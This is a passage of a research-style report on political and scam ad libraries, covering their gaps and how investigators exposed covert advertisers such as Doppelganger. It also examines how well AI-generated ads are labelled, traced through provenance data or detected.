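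Suppose Harbour Families started advertising a year before the referendum was called, with a picture of a child and a warning about gas leaks. The ad would be political under the EU definition if its purpose was to influence the decision on the terminal. Meta would classify it as political if energy or the environment was on its list of social issues for that country. Google would have treated it as an ordinary ad because it names no politician and no vote. All three libraries could be complete by their own definitions and still differ in whether they classify the ad as political.

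Meta's topic lists differ by country and change over time. At the time of Le Pochat's audit, Facebook required advertisers to declare ads about social issues, elections and politics in about 60 countries, and ads about elections and politics alone in about 60 more. Elsewhere it only encouraged declarations, so an advertiser could leave a political ad undeclared without breaking any rule.

Some ads are hard to classify however the rules are worded. The EU regulation exempts official information from governments unless they design it to influence a vote or a law. In October 2025 the Hungarian government advertised its "National Consultation", a questionnaire it sent to every household, with a line about the West's puppets wanting to raise taxes. Hunyadi's team regards the ads as plainly political. Google filed near-identical versions under "Law and Government", "Business and Industrial", "Arts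 and Entertainment" and "Beauty and Personal Care", so a researcher browsing its library by topic would have had to check all four to find them all.

Exemptions for certain types of advertisers and formats leave more ads out of the libraries. Read and Mahoney (2024) found in *Social media platforms fall short on enforcing ads policies* that X left news publishers out of its political ad disclosures. The *Washington Times* had run ads promoting claims that noncitizens were being encouraged to vote. X users viewed these ads at least 66 million times, but X disclosed neither the spending nor the targeting. Paid posts by influencers are often missing too. Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues (2026) note in *The DSA's Blind Spot* that TikTok's library includes creators' promotions only if the creators disclosed them.

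Removing ads creates another gap in the libraries, affecting the ads that investigators most want to see. In *Mapping Compliance*, Sekwenz and Gsenger (2025) interpret Article 39 of the DSA to mean that the content of an illegal or rule-breaking ad is kept only in the "statement of reasons", the notice a platform must issue when it removes something. Meta and Google now ban all political ads in the EU, so any political ad they catch there breaks their rules. Liberties says it is nearly impossible to reconstruct what a removed ad showed from Google's library, even when researchers already suspect a particular account.

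Hunyadi's team found that after the ban, Google's library also stopped displaying political ads from the years when Google allowed them, except for ads it had since moved to other categories. One ad by Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, showed the opposition leader and was now listed under "Arts & Entertainment". Meyer's count of €3.4 million in party spending on Google across 15 countries before the 2024 European elections relied on records that the library no longer displays.

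Ad libraries can lose data fields as well as ads. When Meyer's team went back to Meta's library in August 2025, a few months after their analysis, Meta had stopped showing whom advertisers had targeted in every country they checked, though it still showed who had seen the ads. As a result, the team could no longer verify its own findings. The team also found that Meta's API returned fewer ads and less spending than the website did. For reasons like these, *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, used only the ads in Meta's library on one date, 20 December 2024.

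Meyer also compared the two libraries with 19 requirements that the EU regulation would soon impose. Three could not be judged from a library alone. Of the other 16, Meta fully met nine and Google seven. Neither library showed whether an advertiser's money came from outside the EU, which is one of the first things an investigator of a foreign campaign would want to know.

Meta's spending ranges are often too coarse to give a useful total. In Hungary the top range starts at one million forints (about €2,600) and has no upper limit. Hunyadi's team could say only that NEM had spent at least 24.7 million forints on the 47 ads Meta labelled political. Of those ads, 21 were in the top range and were counted at one million forints each, so the real sum could be far higher. The library gave no spending figures for the other 29 ads, which Meta had not labelled.

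Researchers often replace each spending range with its midpoint, as Civelli and colleagues did in Australia. This can overstate spending when an advertiser buys many small ads. Edelson and colleagues describe one group of pages whose ads cost $23 on average. Facebook's lowest range is $0 to $100, so the midpoint method would count each of those ads as $50, more than twice the actual average.

Data on reach has improved in the EU, where Meta gives exact numbers for unique views but only ranges for impressions, which count repeat viewings by the same person. The 2026 study *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, which covers more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, therefore relied on unique views. Elsewhere, researchers may get no spending data. WatchDog.MD's *Analysis of advertising spending by electoral competitors in the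 campaign* (2025) put candidates' spending on Meta in Moldova's parliamentary campaign at about €237,000 for 2,903 ads, but Google did not disclose what political accounts had spent. X's library was worse. It lacked the content, topic and payer of ads, and the EU fined the company for this in December 2025.

The last gap is how long the libraries keep unlabelled ads. Outside the EU, these ads still leave Meta's library when they stop running, so an undeclared ad from the US midterms of November 2026 is gone unless Meta caught it or somebody saved it while it was live. The EU's one-year rule gives researchers a fair chance to find such ads, but only for a limited time. By December 2026, Article 39 no longer required Meta to keep unlabelled ads that NEM stopped running in October or November 2025.

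### An audit that would settle the question

None of these studies gives a figure that all sides would accept for what share of the political ads people saw are in the library, correctly labelled and with a payer listed. Researchers can't get this figure by starting from the library, because it doesn't contain the ads it missed, so they have to sample ads from users' screens.

Researchers have already built the main parts of such an audit. Le Pochat and colleagues describe a project in which Silva and colleagues collected 38,110 ads from Facebook users during the 2018 Brazilian elections. A machine-learning model identified 835 of them, or 2.2 percent, as political ads that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had marked as political. Mozilla and CheckFirst did the other half by searching the libraries for ads they had seen.

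A combined audit would recruit people at random in each country and, with their consent, use software to record the ads that appear on their screens without saving their friends' posts. The software would have to work on phones, because a browser plug-in can't record what an app displays. The researchers would look for each ad in the library a few days later and again after the campaign, to see what had disappeared. Coders who didn't know the platform's decision would judge whether each ad was political under one published definition, and would mark doubtful cases. The results would show separately how many ads were missing from the library, how many lacked a label and how many had no payer listed.

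If about 65 percent of ads are in the library, a random sample of roughly 1,000 is enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points. Studying undeclared political ads takes a much larger sample because they are rare. At the rate Silva's team found in Brazil, researchers would need to record about 45,000 ads to collect 1,000 undeclared political ones. They would need more in practice, since one person's feed tends to repeat the same ads.

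The audit would still tend to miss very small campaigns. Suppose Harbour Families' ad reached 200,000 people in a country with four million adults. A panel of 1,000 would include about 50 people who had seen it. If the firm had aimed the same ad at 2,000 people in a single port district, the expected number would be half a person, and the audit would more likely than not miss the ad. The panel could also confirm that the library included an ad, labelled it political and named a payer, but not whether the name was real.

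## How deceptive advertisers hide, and how some were found

The payer's name in an ad library is usually whatever the advertiser typed. In Meta's EU library, CheckFirst found advertisers that had entered a full stop, a zero or the word "Fake". Others used names apparently generated by a program, such as "Prof. Abdullah Schulist". Looking up such a name in a company register doesn't identify the advertiser. But an advertiser that hides behind many pages tends to reuse text, pictures, phone numbers or web addresses across them, and researchers have exposed several networks by looking for these repeats.

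### Pages that run the same ads

Edelson and colleagues looked for deceptive advertisers in Facebook's US political ad archive. During the 2018 midterm elections, such advertisers had often published the same or nearly the same content on many pages. The team therefore wrote software to group pages that ran very similar ads without declaring that they were working together. The researchers then went through the groups by hand, looking at page names, websites, ad texts and links.

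Most of the 172 groups found were harmless, though the breakdown by type adds up to 186. Seventy were political campaigns whose ads also ran on the pages of allies, 35 were non-profits and 18 were ordinary businesses. AARP, the American association of retired people, has a page for every state, and 46 of them ran nearly identical ads, each naming itself as the payer. Nearly identical ads are therefore only a lead, and somebody still has to work out who is behind them.

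Sixteen groups looked much worse, because their pages posed as separate communities and named payers that did not appear to exist. One group had 23 pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio", "Union Patriots" for union members and "Gathering Together" for black women. The pages began with mostly apolitical posts and added political ones later, usually on several pages at once. Relative to population, the pages' ads appeared about six times as often in Iowa as in the country as a whole.

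The 16 groups ran 19,526 ads worth at least $3.86 million, according to NYU Tandon's announcement of the research, *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook* (2020). The announcement also states that Facebook took 210 days on average to shut such groups down. This goes further than the paper, in which 210 days is the average time between a group's first and last ad. The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the owner had removed a page.

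The method could find only advertisers whose ads were already in the political archive, and the team warned that it was "not robust to evasion". An operator who rewrote every ad would probably have avoided detection.

### Doppelganger: the library and the leak

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that has run since 2022. It copied the websites of European and American news outlets, filled the copies with articles hostile to Ukraine, and bought Facebook ads to bring in readers. The Social Design Agency (SDA), the sanctioned Russian firm whose ad spending CheckFirst estimated, ran much of the operation.

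Outsiders first found small pieces of the operation by hand. In August 2022, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, came across six fake pages buying ads about Germany's coming energy crisis. Meta reviewed them together with leads from German media and uncovered 1,633 accounts and 703 pages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022). The jump from six pages to 703 suggests how much more a company can find with its own account data. Reset Tech, a non-profit that studies online platforms, later spotted hundreds of thousands of mostly dormant pages because their automatically generated names followed a pattern.

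Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics used Meta's whole EU ad library, including ads not declared as political. Bouchaud trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labelled ads in 14 languages to judge from an ad's text whether it met Meta's definition of political. Among the undeclared ads that the model judged political, he linked any two that were copies, translations or rewordings of each other, and treated each linked set as a possible campaign.

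One campaign resembled earlier descriptions of Doppelganger. It ran 3,826 ads in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024, five to ten times the scale anyone had reported. The ads' combined reach was 38 million accounts, which counts people who saw several ads more than once. Meta had caught fewer than one in five of the ads. AI Forensics nevertheless credited Meta with publishing enough data for the study, which X, Snapchat and Bing had not done.

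The library showed the network's ads but did not identify the people behind them. Evidence about them came in 2024, when an anonymous source gave thousands of SDA files to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the news site Delfi Estonia. CheckFirst, AI Forensics and Reset Tech compared these files with more than 8,000 Doppelganger ads that AI Forensics had found in the library and 500 older ones that Reset Tech had identified.

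The files included 452 cartoons. Meta's library does not let researchers download the pictures in ads directly, so the team captured previews of 6,220 ads and extracted the images. It then computed a fingerprint for each image that stays almost the same if somebody adds a border or compresses the file. By comparing fingerprints, it matched 76 of the cartoons to 360 ads. Based on dates in the files, 68 percent of these cartoons ran as ads less than a week after they were created. An SDA artist drew one on 14 November 2023 about German taxpayers throwing money into a Ukrainian grave. By 17 November it was running on a page called "Clever Finance Kingdom", and over the following weekend Meta approved 34 more copies.

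| Question | Ad library | Leaked files |
|---|---|---|
| What did the ads show, and when? | Text, previews of pictures, dates | Drafts, planning documents and creation dates |
| How many people saw them? | Reach in the EU from August 2023 | Reach and clicks for some ads from 2022 |
| What did they cost? | No exact figure | Exact costs for the 2022 ads |
| Who made them? | Invented names | The SDA's own files |
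| Did the makers use AI? | No information | Minutes of a June 2023 meeting on making memes and cartoons with ChatGPT |

Some findings needed both sources. The 480 leaked screenshots showed that in mid-2022 the SDA paid an average of $3.22 to reach 1,000 accounts. The library gave the reach of the later ads but not their price. By combining the two, the team estimated that Meta received about $330,000 for the ads it had found from August 2023 to October 2024. The stated margin of error, a few thousand dollars, reflects only how much prices varied between screenshots. Prices may have changed in the following two years, so the estimate is much less certain than that margin suggests.

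The leaked minutes also offer a rare view of enforcement from the advertiser's side. In June 2024, SDA staff noted that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, but they still saw openings in France, Italy and Poland. The investigators knew of no such ban. If the staff were right about Germany, Meta could obstruct the SDA in one country while the same ads continued elsewhere. That would be good evidence that disclosure mainly needs better enforcement.

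Sceptics worry that operators study what others publish about them, and the files show that the SDA did. Its staff collected press coverage of Doppelganger, counted fact-checks of their own material, and used a Meta report on disinformation to argue that their work was succeeding and should expand. They were partly promoting themselves to their funders, but they also discussed how to adapt. The firm moved towards milder, less political content, and one note suggested that cat videos were doing well.

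Auditors predicted that finding deceptive advertisers would usually take a leak or a tip. The Doppelganger case partly supports this. Bouchaud mapped the network from library entries, using earlier reports to recognise it, but proving that the SDA drew the cartoons took evidence from inside the firm.

### False names and shared phone numbers

In October 2024, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used the US political archive to describe eight networks that had run more than 160,000 ads about elections or social issues on more than 340 Facebook pages. The networks had spent just over $25 million, and Meta had shown the ads nearly 900 million times.

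Most of the networks belonged to companies that collect and sell people's personal details, so their aim was money rather than votes. Some ads used AI-generated imitations of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's voices to promise viewers $6,400. Others offered health insurance subsidies, and some people who clicked on them lost their existing cover. But like covert political campaigns, these advertisers needed to hide who they were, and they managed to do so inside the political archive. More than 100,000 of the ads did not accurately name the person or organisation responsible, although Meta requires it.

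The reporters first searched the library for words such as "stimulus", "burial" and "$6400". They checked each page by hand, then looked for other pages from the same advertiser, other ads that led to the same websites, and other pages with the same payer details. The largest network, which the reporters called Patriot Democracy after a name on many of its accounts, had 232 pages. The payer details on these pages used three web domains, all on one server, and often had the same phone numbers or street addresses.

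The trail still did not lead to a person, because the addresses often belonged to co-working spaces or parcel shops and the domain's owner had kept the registration private. One of the other groups was easier to trace because the companies behind it appeared in public records and had drawn the attention of insurance investigators in Alaska and lawyers for a California county.

Meta told ProPublica that its systems had already disabled a large share of the pages and that it had acted on the rest. The reporters found that Meta had acted against roughly 140 pages, less than half the total, before they contacted the company. After Meta removed many more, four of the networks still ran over 5,000 ads in October. A year later the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that had shared data with ProPublica, identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on Meta's platforms, according to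 an AFP report in SpaceDaily. Many used deepfake videos of American politicians.

### What each way of hiding leaves in the record

An advertiser can hide by not declaring that an ad is political. If Meta misses the omission, the ad leaves no lasting public record outside the EU. In the EU, the ad's text, picture, dates and reach stay public for a year, but its cost is not shown.

**Throwaway pages.** DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) describes 568 ads from pages with generic names and stolen pictures. The pages typically disappeared within a day, after which nobody outside Meta could look at their followers or earlier posts. The ads for French and German readers fell under the EU's storage rule, but DFRLab could no longer find the ones aimed at Ukraine in the library after their deletion, so the only record of those outside Meta is what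 people saved beforehand.

**Hijacked or purchased pages.** Patriot Democracy ran more than 300 ads on the verified page of Adam Klotz, a Fox News weather forecaster, after hackers took it over. The ads listed the payer as "Klotz Policy Group", which reporters could not find in any business register they checked. In Hungary, according to the news site Telex, the operator of an Instagram page contacted about 50 popular meme accounts in August 2025 and offered up to four million forints (about €10,000) for each. Several owners suspected that the buyer wanted the accounts for political messages once Meta's ban began, according to Liberties. A sudden change of subject or an untraceable payer is a better clue to a change of ownership than the page's age, followers or verification badge.

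Some advertisers use cloaking, which shows the platform's reviewers an innocent page and sends ordinary users to a different one. The Social Science Research Council reports that Reset Tech found cloaking in Facebook ads for fake medical treatments. Some of the pages behind those ads came from networks of disposable accounts that had also served Doppelganger. The ad library still shows the ad, its dates, its link and other ads with the same link, but a researcher who follows the link may also get the innocent page. To learn what users saw, the researcher needs a screenshot from one of them.

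Advertisers can make a campaign harder to detect by wording each ad differently. In October 2023 Doppelganger ran 222 ads in France that mentioned Israel, but they used only 47 different texts. Each text appeared almost five times on average, so the ads were fairly easy to match. A chatbot could write a new text for every ad at almost no cost. If the firm behind Harbour Families, the invented residents' group, ran 200 differently worded ads on 40 pages, software that looked for near-copies would probably find nothing. Software that compared meaning, as Bouchaud's did, might still link the ads, but it might also link them to real residents who opposed the terminal for the same reasons. A larger share of its matches would then be wrong, and the researcher would have to rely on shared links, payer details and launch times.

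The deceptive advertisers in these cases have had little need to go that far. AI Forensics noticed that when Meta correctly classified an ad as political, it did not consistently classify copies the same way. ProPublica found that Meta also missed some copies of ads it had already banned. Better matching would help Meta catch more copies, but it would also give advertisers a reason to use AI to make each ad different.

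### When a platform bans political ads

The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Each political ad must carry a label and a notice stating who sponsored it, how much the sponsor paid and whether the ad was targeted at particular groups. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy political ads. The notices are to go into a public European repository, which was not ready when the rules took effect. The regulation relies on advertisers to declare that an ad is political, as the platforms' own systems had done.

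Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop taking political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Meta argued that it would otherwise have to offer a product that didn't work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) points out that Meta did have a choice. Meta's ban is also wider than the law. It covers ads on social issues such as health, crime, immigration and the economy, so it can block charity campaigns unrelated to elections.

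Google's ban began on 22 September and Meta's on 6 October. Since then, Meta's political archive has gained no new EU entries except ads that Meta catches breaking its ban. Before the bans, researchers could calculate who was paying for political ads. Hunyadi and colleagues report that government-affiliated advertisers paid 87 percent of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) that political advertisers in Hungary spent on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025* explains that usable spending data stopped in late September, which ended the think tank's monitoring more than six months before the election.

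The ads that still got through often left incomplete records. Liberties found that, around the start of Meta's ban, the library kept the spending range, audience size and targeting of ads that Meta had removed but no longer displayed their text or video. For ads that Meta missed, researchers could watch the video but not see the spending, audience size or targeting. Telex noticed that political ads still running after 22 September later appeared in Google's library as if they had ended that day, and Liberties confirmed this in late October. Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on the library would have concluded that Google had enforced its ban on time.

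### Hungary's election under the ban

Hungarian advertisers tested the ban at once. The National Resistance Movement's first three AI-generated videos, which included an animal fable and a Minecraft parody about the opposition leader Péter Magyar, had more than 30 million views by 22 October and had reached over 3.5 million people, in a country of fewer than 10 million. The agency behind a government-aligned network of "citizen circles" placed more than 620 recruitment ads, many of them after the ban began, that linked to forms collecting personal data.

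Lakmusz reports that Political Capital monitored 407 politicians and groups in the first six weeks of 2026 and found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms. All but one came from people or organisations linked to the governing party, Fidesz, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), and Meta labelled many of them as political only after they had circulated. On TikTok, which also bans political ads, Lakmusz describes a Fidesz candidate who appeared in several videos advertised by a non-profit she had founded.

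Like the search in Cyprus, this one started from a list of known names, so it can't show how many unknown advertisers broke the ban.

Observers disagree about the ban's effect. Liberties (2026), in its brief on the official campaign, concludes that the ban did not reduce attempts to influence voters online, which moved to undeclared ads, proxy pages, coordinated fake accounts and paid influencers. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), from the EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, agrees that the governing side repeatedly broke the ban and that Meta enforced it poorly. But the report also finds that the volume of political ads was clearly lower than in previous elections, and journalists at Lakmusz think the ban did more good than harm because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda.

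The two findings are compatible because one covers only ads and the other covers every way of reaching voters. The fall in ads is credible even without spending data, because a party that had openly bought ads in bulk now had to evade a filter to run them. The claim that overall influence did not fall is harder to check, because nobody has a total for influencers and proxy pages before or after the ban.

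AI and foreign interference mattered less than many had feared. EDMO judged that most of the AI-generated material was easy to recognise and so had little power to deceive. EDMO also linked several disinformation campaigns to known Russian groups, but these campaigns reached far fewer people than domestic actors did. These judgements cover only what the monitors found, so they don't account for any operation that went unnoticed.

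The breaches continued after the election. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with Political Capital, reports recurring failures on Facebook, Google and TikTok and examines an influence operation on Facebook during the campaign. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians' ads still running. Meta rejected the ads that broke its rules after someone alerted it to them, much as it had in Cyprus.

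### When the platform repeats the search

Internal Meta documents give reason to doubt an assumption behind most of these investigations, that the ad library gives outsiders roughly the same picture of the platform whatever they search for. Reuters described the documents in December 2025, in a story that Carrier Management republished.

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. Meta feared that Japan would make it check every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were searching the ad library to see how well Meta was dealing with scam ads. They worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find these ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they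 were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week.

According to one document, the aim was to make the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Japan did not introduce the identity checks, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for use in the US, Europe, India, Brazil and other markets. Staff compiled lists of the words regulators in each country might search for. Meta also set the library to show only active ads by default and began rechecking every ad that a new search returned. Managers considered removing keyword search but decided against it because regulators might object.

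Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading because the company also removed them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that every deletion removed a real ad, but the deletions also made the search results an unreliable measure of how many scam ads were running. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 300 of them contain words on the regulators' list. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators' searches find nothing, while 97 percent of the scam ads remain. To estimate the total, the regulators would need search words that Meta could not predict, or a random sample of all ads.

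The documents concern scams, and Reuters did not report that Meta did the same with political ads. They still matter to anyone searching the library for influence campaigns. A fixed list of search words becomes less reliable the longer it is used, particularly once somebody publishes it. Bouchaud's approach of collecting the ads in bulk and then looking for links is harder to anticipate. Since a search may itself cause Meta to recheck and remove the ads it returns, a researcher should save the results the first time.

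Meta's staff also studied the identity checks that the company was trying to avoid. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those that had submitted their details. After Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, Meta's tests found that scam ads there fell by up to 29 percent. Taiwan's government reports a 96 percent fall in investment scams, but it credits stricter rules as a whole and has also built its own system to scan Meta's ads. Meta's system showed some of the ads blocked in Taiwan more often to people in other countries. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, and decided to verify them only where the law required it.

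## Can a record show that AI was used?

An ad library entry shows the finished ad but usually not how it was made. In the Doppelganger case, researchers learned only from the leaked minutes that there was a plan to make cartoons with ChatGPT.

A public record can indicate that an ad used AI if the advertiser declares it, the file carries provenance data (metadata or a watermark that records how it was made), or detection software flags the finished ad. Each of these can fail without leaving a sign, so a record can sometimes show that an ad contains synthetic media but almost never that it doesn't.

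### When the advertiser has to declare it

In November 2023, Meta announced a disclosure rule for ads about elections, politics and social issues. Advertisers must declare any realistic image, video or recording that software made or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not, a person who does not exist, or an event that did not happen. Meta then adds a note to the ad and to its library entry. Google has required a prominent disclosure on election ads with similar content since the same month. These declarations have lost most of their use in the EU because both companies now refuse the ads they apply to there.

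*Can We Trust AI Labels?*, a guide from the West African journalism centre CJID, explains that TikTok, which bans political ads, and YouTube let people declare synthetic material when they upload it, and that Meta also adds an "AI Info" label automatically when it finds certain signals in a file.

In 2026 Meta and Google extended AI labelling to ads in general. Google added AI disclosures to ads on Search, YouTube and Discover a month after Meta began detecting ads made with other companies' AI tools, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide by the marketing company Billo. AdSpyder, which sells software for studying competitors' ads, describes Google's version as a panel headed "How this ad was made", which viewers can reach through their ad settings. The panel helps someone who has just seen the ad, but a researcher who finds it months later needs the same information in the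 ad library, and a filter for it. Article 39 of the DSA requires neither. The two main counts of AI-made ads in 2026 took much more work than using a filter would.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US election advertising, made one of these counts. Its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for AI visuals, then confirmed the ads its coders flagged. In May, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported the project's first count, 33 ads and $19.7 million of spending. In September, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported the second. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the October total, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the share of those ads that carried a disclaimer.

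| Count published in 2026 | AI-made political ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | more than $137 million | 27% |

In the whole 2024 cycle the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads. Between September and October the list grew by 56 ads, but the number with a disclaimer rose only from about 51 to about 59, so the disclosed share fell. If the project removed nothing from its list, roughly one in seven of the new ads had a disclaimer. Ads without one also cost more on average. In September they made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending.

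The true share of ads that were disclosed is probably below even 27 percent. The staff could find disclosed ads by searching for the disclaimer, but an undisclosed ad had to look odd to a coder or catch a reporter's attention. The project says its list is an undercount, and the ads it missed are likely to be mostly undisclosed.

These sponsors were mostly candidates and political groups campaigning under their own names. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads by the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, that used AI to show the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ads did not disclose the AI, and Georgia law does not require them to. A Michigan ad put the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed into a made-up family photograph and an invented board game, and it carried a written and a spoken notice. Two examples are too few to tell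 how much the law matters. A proper test would compare the ads covered by a state disclosure law with the rest of the 220.

Judging by the midterms, most advertisers with nothing to hide about their identity don't label their AI material, so an unlabelled ad gives an investigator very little reason for suspicion. The auditors had expected honest advertisers to label it and covert ones not to. The use of AI was a better clue to an advertiser's party than to secrecy. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending.

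### When the file carries the evidence

Provenance data should be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the advertiser's honesty. The best-known format is Content Credentials, a signed record inside the file that can name the camera, editing software or AI system used. The group behind the standard, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), lists hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to a *Washington Post* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The signature makes it hard to alter the record unnoticed, but a person or a platform's own software can still remove the record. The system is also voluntary, so a platform may ignore the data.

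The *Post* uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, and it made the notice hard to find, according to a summary by PodcastVideos.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in the autumn of 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. In March 2026 it tried again with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results:

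| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Whether an AI-generated post was labelled depended on the AI tool, the device used for the upload and the platform. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. Labelling can evidently work when the AI company marks its output and the platform reads the mark. Meta was not very good at either marking or reading. Its own image generator did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops that standard.

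These percentages are probably too high for covert campaigns. Indicator used tools from three large companies that had promised to support labelling, but an operator may use a tool that adds no mark for the platform to detect. Indicator also tested ordinary posts, and platforms may treat ads differently.

The little evidence on ads looks worse. In September 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, collected files from Facebook and Instagram ads in Meta's library. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the company checked 971 of them for provenance metadata and found none. The advertisers' tools may never have added any, or it may have been lost between the tool and the copy in the library. Outsiders can't tell which, because only Meta holds the file as the advertiser uploaded it.

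Platforms' own totals don't help much either. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform, so the total could reflect excellent or very poor labelling. If TikTok labelled only a third of the synthetic content, as in Indicator's test, the real total would be about 230 million, but that estimate is unreliable because Indicator's posts were not a sample of what people upload. Billo's guide gives a total of more than 3 billion labelled pieces of content, presumably for a different period or region, but it doesn't show how much went unlabelled either.

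Provenance data can still settle whether AI was used in a particular case. On 9 June 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted a picture of what appeared to be a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact reports that Google's Gemini detected that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. That is strong evidence, because Google was checking for its own product. The check identified the tool but not the person who used it, which hardly mattered here because Abbott had posted the picture under his own name.

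### When a detector flags it

A detector can examine any file, whether or not somebody marked it. Resemble AI's study is the largest recent attempt to do this with ads from Meta's library. The company searched the library for the names of 509 companies in 26 industries and collected 37,768 images and videos from 15,433 ads. Its own detection product labeled 3,379 of the files, or 8.9 percent, "Fake", and Resemble counted these as AI-made or manipulated. It judged that 70 percent of the files labeled "Fake" imitated a real photograph or real footage. Only two of the 3,379 files came from ads whose text mentioned AI.

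Resemble has an obvious conflict of interest in this study, since it sells the detector and advertises it on the report's last page. The "Fake" verdicts came from that software, and Resemble had no independent way to know how the advertisers had made most of the files. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of real files, about 700 of the 3,379 flags would be mistakes. At 9 percent, all of them could be. Nothing suggests that the detector is that inaccurate, but the count alone cannot rule it out.

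Resemble says "every rate is a floor", because it checked the main collection only for visual signs of AI. In a smaller collection of betting, prediction-market and cryptocurrency ads, it also checked the sound, and it found 62 of the 142 fakes only through that check. So the main count probably missed many ads with a cloned voice over genuine footage. But a rate is a floor only if the missed fakes outnumber the false alarms.

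Resemble found two disclosures, but it looked only for mentions of AI in the text accompanying each ad. An advertiser could have put a notice inside the picture, and Meta could have added its own label. The study is therefore good evidence that advertisers seldom mention AI in their text, but weaker evidence that viewers were given no notice at all.

The 37,768 files also don't represent Meta's ads as a whole. A search for a brand name also returns ads by shops, creators and scam pages that mention the brand, and Resemble had to separate these by hand or by rule. The ads are for furniture, flights and medical services, and the study has no separate figure for political ads. Still, the study gives the best available idea of how often ordinary advertisers use visible AI.

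Some AI companies also offer detectors for their own output. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, looked for such tools at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not seem to have one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images its own AI had made.

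An investigator with an unfamiliar picture would therefore have to try each company's detector in turn. A match would be informative, but if none matched, the picture could be genuine, it could come from a company without a detector, or a detector could have missed it.

### Who must label what

The main legal duties in the EU come from Article 50 of the AI Act. *Providers*, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can read, so that others can detect their artificial origin. According to the European Commission, *deployers*, who use the systems to make something, must disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public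 on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, which Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) dates to 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the transparency duties in place. According to ComplianceHub, providers of AI systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer systems had to do so from their first day. Another ComplianceHub guide points out that this extension did not cover deployers, so an advertiser could not wait for its software supplier before labelling a deepfake. Resemble collected its files in September, during the extension, so its result of 0 out of 971 is a useful baseline for measuring whether the marking rule makes a difference.

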